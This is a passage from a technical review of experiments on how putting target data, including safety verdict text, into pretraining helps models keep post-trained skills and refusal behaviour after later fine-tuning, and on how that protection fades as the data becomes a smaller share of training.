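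In the main test, every model was post-trained on music text until it stopped improving. All of the models then predicted music text about equally well, regardless of how much of it they had seen in pretraining. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

Those models had also seen more music in total, so the researchers ran a second test in which every model saw the music data exactly once, split differently between pretraining and post-training. Saving all of it for post-training gave the best result immediately afterward, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the best result after the models were trained on chemistry. A developer who compares models only right after post-training would therefore choose a recipe whose results hold up less well under further training.

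Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified network of two linear layers. Its knowledge of a task consists of features, each with a strength, and it learns strong features before weak ones. Some features matter only for the post-training data:

1. Without early exposure, such a feature has zero strength in pretraining, so the network does not learn it.
2. Post-training cannot create it either, because in this network a feature that starts at zero stays there. Post-training has to alter features that other tasks also use.
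3. Later fine-tuning overwrites those shared features, and the network forgets.
4. If a share α of the pretraining data comes from the post-training set, a feature with strength β in that set has an effective strength of αβ in pretraining. If αβ is large enough, the network learns the feature early and post-training can build on it.
5. Later fine-tuning leaves the feature alone, because the new data never activates it.

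Real networks can learn new features in post-training, so step 2 is a strong simplification. Still, the general pattern fits a result on safety. Li and colleagues put safety verdicts into pretraining text. They found that longer fine-tuning quickly erased verdict-writing in models that had learned it only in post-training, while models that had also learned it in pretraining retained the behavior better.

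Early music exposure and early safety text had opposite results, but the experiments used the data very differently. Feng and colleagues mixed the music into pretraining and then reinforced it by post-training on the same data. Lu and colleagues trained on the safety text in one block, followed it with web text, and never used it again.

Feng and colleagues also trained models with 1 billion parameters and found a similar benefit, but they did not estimate whether it changed with model size. Replay, which mixes a little general text into post-training, was however less effective at preserving the post-trained skill in the larger model. Feng and colleagues did not test preference training or reinforcement learning as the later stage.

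### Dilution can look like an effect of size

Lu and colleagues repeated their comparison from later points in OLMo's pretraining, again with 500 million tokens of web or safety text at the end, to measure how protection fades as the safety text becomes a smaller share of the training data.

| Tokens before the last 500 million | Relative dose | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
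| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4.001 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

(The first figure is higher than the earlier 8.2 because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text.)

The middle value is very uncertain. Its standard deviation across three runs is 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −8 to 14. But a second experiment supports the overall decline. Starting again from 49 billion tokens, the researchers shortened the safety text to 50 million tokens, or 0.1%, and still saw clear protection, but with 5 million tokens, or 0.01%, they saw almost none. Five million tokens after a short run did about as little as 500 million after a long one, which suggests that safety text's share of training matters more than its amount.

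A ceiling effect may also help explain the low figure at 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, the web branch still refused 85% of harmful requests on average, compared with about 57% in the early experiment, so it can have lost at most 15 points. If safety text again prevented a quarter of the loss, protection would be under 4 points even without any dilution. The safety branch finished slightly behind on two of the three benchmarks, so there is no sign that the ceiling hid a benefit, but some of the fall in protection from 9.1 points is probably unrelated to dose.

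Now suppose that a developer has 500 million tokens of safety text and trains three models on 50 tokens per parameter each. If protection depends only on relative dose, the results would look like this:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Relative dose | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 billion | 1% | About 9 points |
| 10 billion | 500 billion | 0.1% | About 3 points |
| 100 billion | 5 trillion | 0.01% | About 0.5 points |

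Protection would almost disappear as the models grew, even though every figure in the last column comes from models with 1 billion parameters. Statistical adjustment could not separate the effect of tokens from the effect of parameters, because the two rise in exact proportion.

The late documents that Tice and colleagues used still had a large effect after post-training at a dose of about 0.09%, though on a closely matched test, so relative dose is not a universal rule either. The simplified network of Feng and colleagues also suggests that dilution has a limited effect when the safety text is spread throughout pretraining. In such networks, learning a feature takes time roughly proportional to 1/(αβ). If the text's share falls to a tenth but training is ten times as long, the network trains on the same number of relevant examples and should learn the feature about as well.

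To offset dilution by keeping safety text at 1% of the training data, a developer would need about 5 billion tokens of it after 504 billion training tokens, and 40 billion after 4 trillion. Lu and colleagues did not try this. Their safety corpus has only 219 million distinct tokens, so reaching 40 billion would require repeating it about 180 times. Repetition may not help much, since a single pass through the corpus protected the early model nearly as well as the usual 2.3 passes, so the developer would probably have to write new text.
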